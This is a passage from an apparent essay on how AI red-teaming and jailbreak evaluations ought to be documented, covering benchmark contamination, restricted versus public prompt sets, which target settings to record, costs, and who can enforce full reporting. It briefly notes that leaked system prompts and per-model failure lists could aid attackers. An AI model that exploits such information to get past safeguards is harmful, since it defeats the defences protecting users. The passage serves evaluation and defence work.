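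Their second reply is about the benchmark itself. Developers can train a model on published prompts or tune it to get better ratings from a published judge, which would raise its score without making it more robust. Maple and colleagues cite a review, BenchRisk, which found that most public benchmarks have almost no useful life. They regard the public practice set as a temporary compromise and plan to draw future requests from MLCommons's private set.

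SORRY-Bench and JBDistill take approaches between full secrecy and full release. SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, restricts access to its data and gives each version a number, while JBDistill generates fresh prompts to replace old ones. Both let more people check the work than the MLCommons policy does, though restricted access requires someone to decide whom to trust.

The arguments for secrecy are much weaker for most facts about the target. The paper names the models but omits the decoding settings, prompt templates, software versions and dates of the runs, all of which MLCommons recorded. Knowing that a model ran at temperature 0.7 would hardly help an attacker, and it gives developers nothing to train on. MLCommons could publish these settings without weakening its policy, which already allows it to release system versions.

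Two kinds of information about a target are more sensitive. The first is a company's live system prompt and filter settings. Attackers can use these to learn how its defences work, so an evaluator might publish a summary and keep the full text for auditors. The second is a list of which models fail on which hazards. Someone who wanted help with a weapon could use it to choose an open model to download, but a company choosing a model for a children's app could also use it to rule out unsafe ones.

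### What it costs and who can insist on it

Most of the eleven items take almost no effort to record during the test. Recovering them later can be hard or impossible, as it was for Shen and colleagues, who had to work out their targets from run times. Only the unmodified-request rate needs extra answers from the target. For the invented assistant, sending 200 requests up to 20 times each takes at most 4,000 answers, the same maximum as the attack. The baseline might therefore double the bill for target answers, but it adds nothing to the cost of the attacker model. At 500 tokens per answer, complete logs of both runs would take up roughly 16 megabytes, plus the prompts.

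Checking the judge takes the most work. The 9,000 labels calculated earlier for five targets and four tools would take one person about 150 hours at a minute each. A small laboratory could label a few dozen answers per target and publish the resulting wide margins of error. Repeating complete runs also takes substantial resources. Nguyen and colleagues recommend it but didn't do it in their own study.

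Even a well-funded evaluator may not be able to find out what precision a closed model uses, which filters are running or whether the model has changed since last week, because the provider may not disclose it. The evaluator can record the exact model name used in each call, the dates, and any settings the provider allows users to change. Sending the same small set of requests at the start and end of the test would help reveal any change in between. A licence can also prevent an evaluator from naming the model. MLCommons gives developers 14 days' notice and names a model only if its licence permits. If the name has to be hidden, the other ten entries lose most of their value to outsiders.

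Few people can require a complete record. Chouldechova et al. and Nguyen et al. can only recommend one. Among academic projects, JailbreakBench comes closest to enforcement, because its developers require entrants to publish their attack prompts to join the leaderboard. Those prompts document the attack better than they document a commercial target. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, but the Act itself doesn't list which target settings to record. The ISO specifications will be voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

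Buyers have more power because they can refuse to sign. They can use OWASP's criteria to ask for logs and an explanation of the scores. usd's *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026) calls the guide too general in places, though usd sells security tests by human experts and also objects to the guide's emphasis on automated tools. A buyer can partly make up for the guide's generality by writing the eleven items into the contract. If the target is the buyer's own chatbot, the buyer's staff can supply many of the entries, since they wrote the system prompt and decided which tools the chatbot could use.
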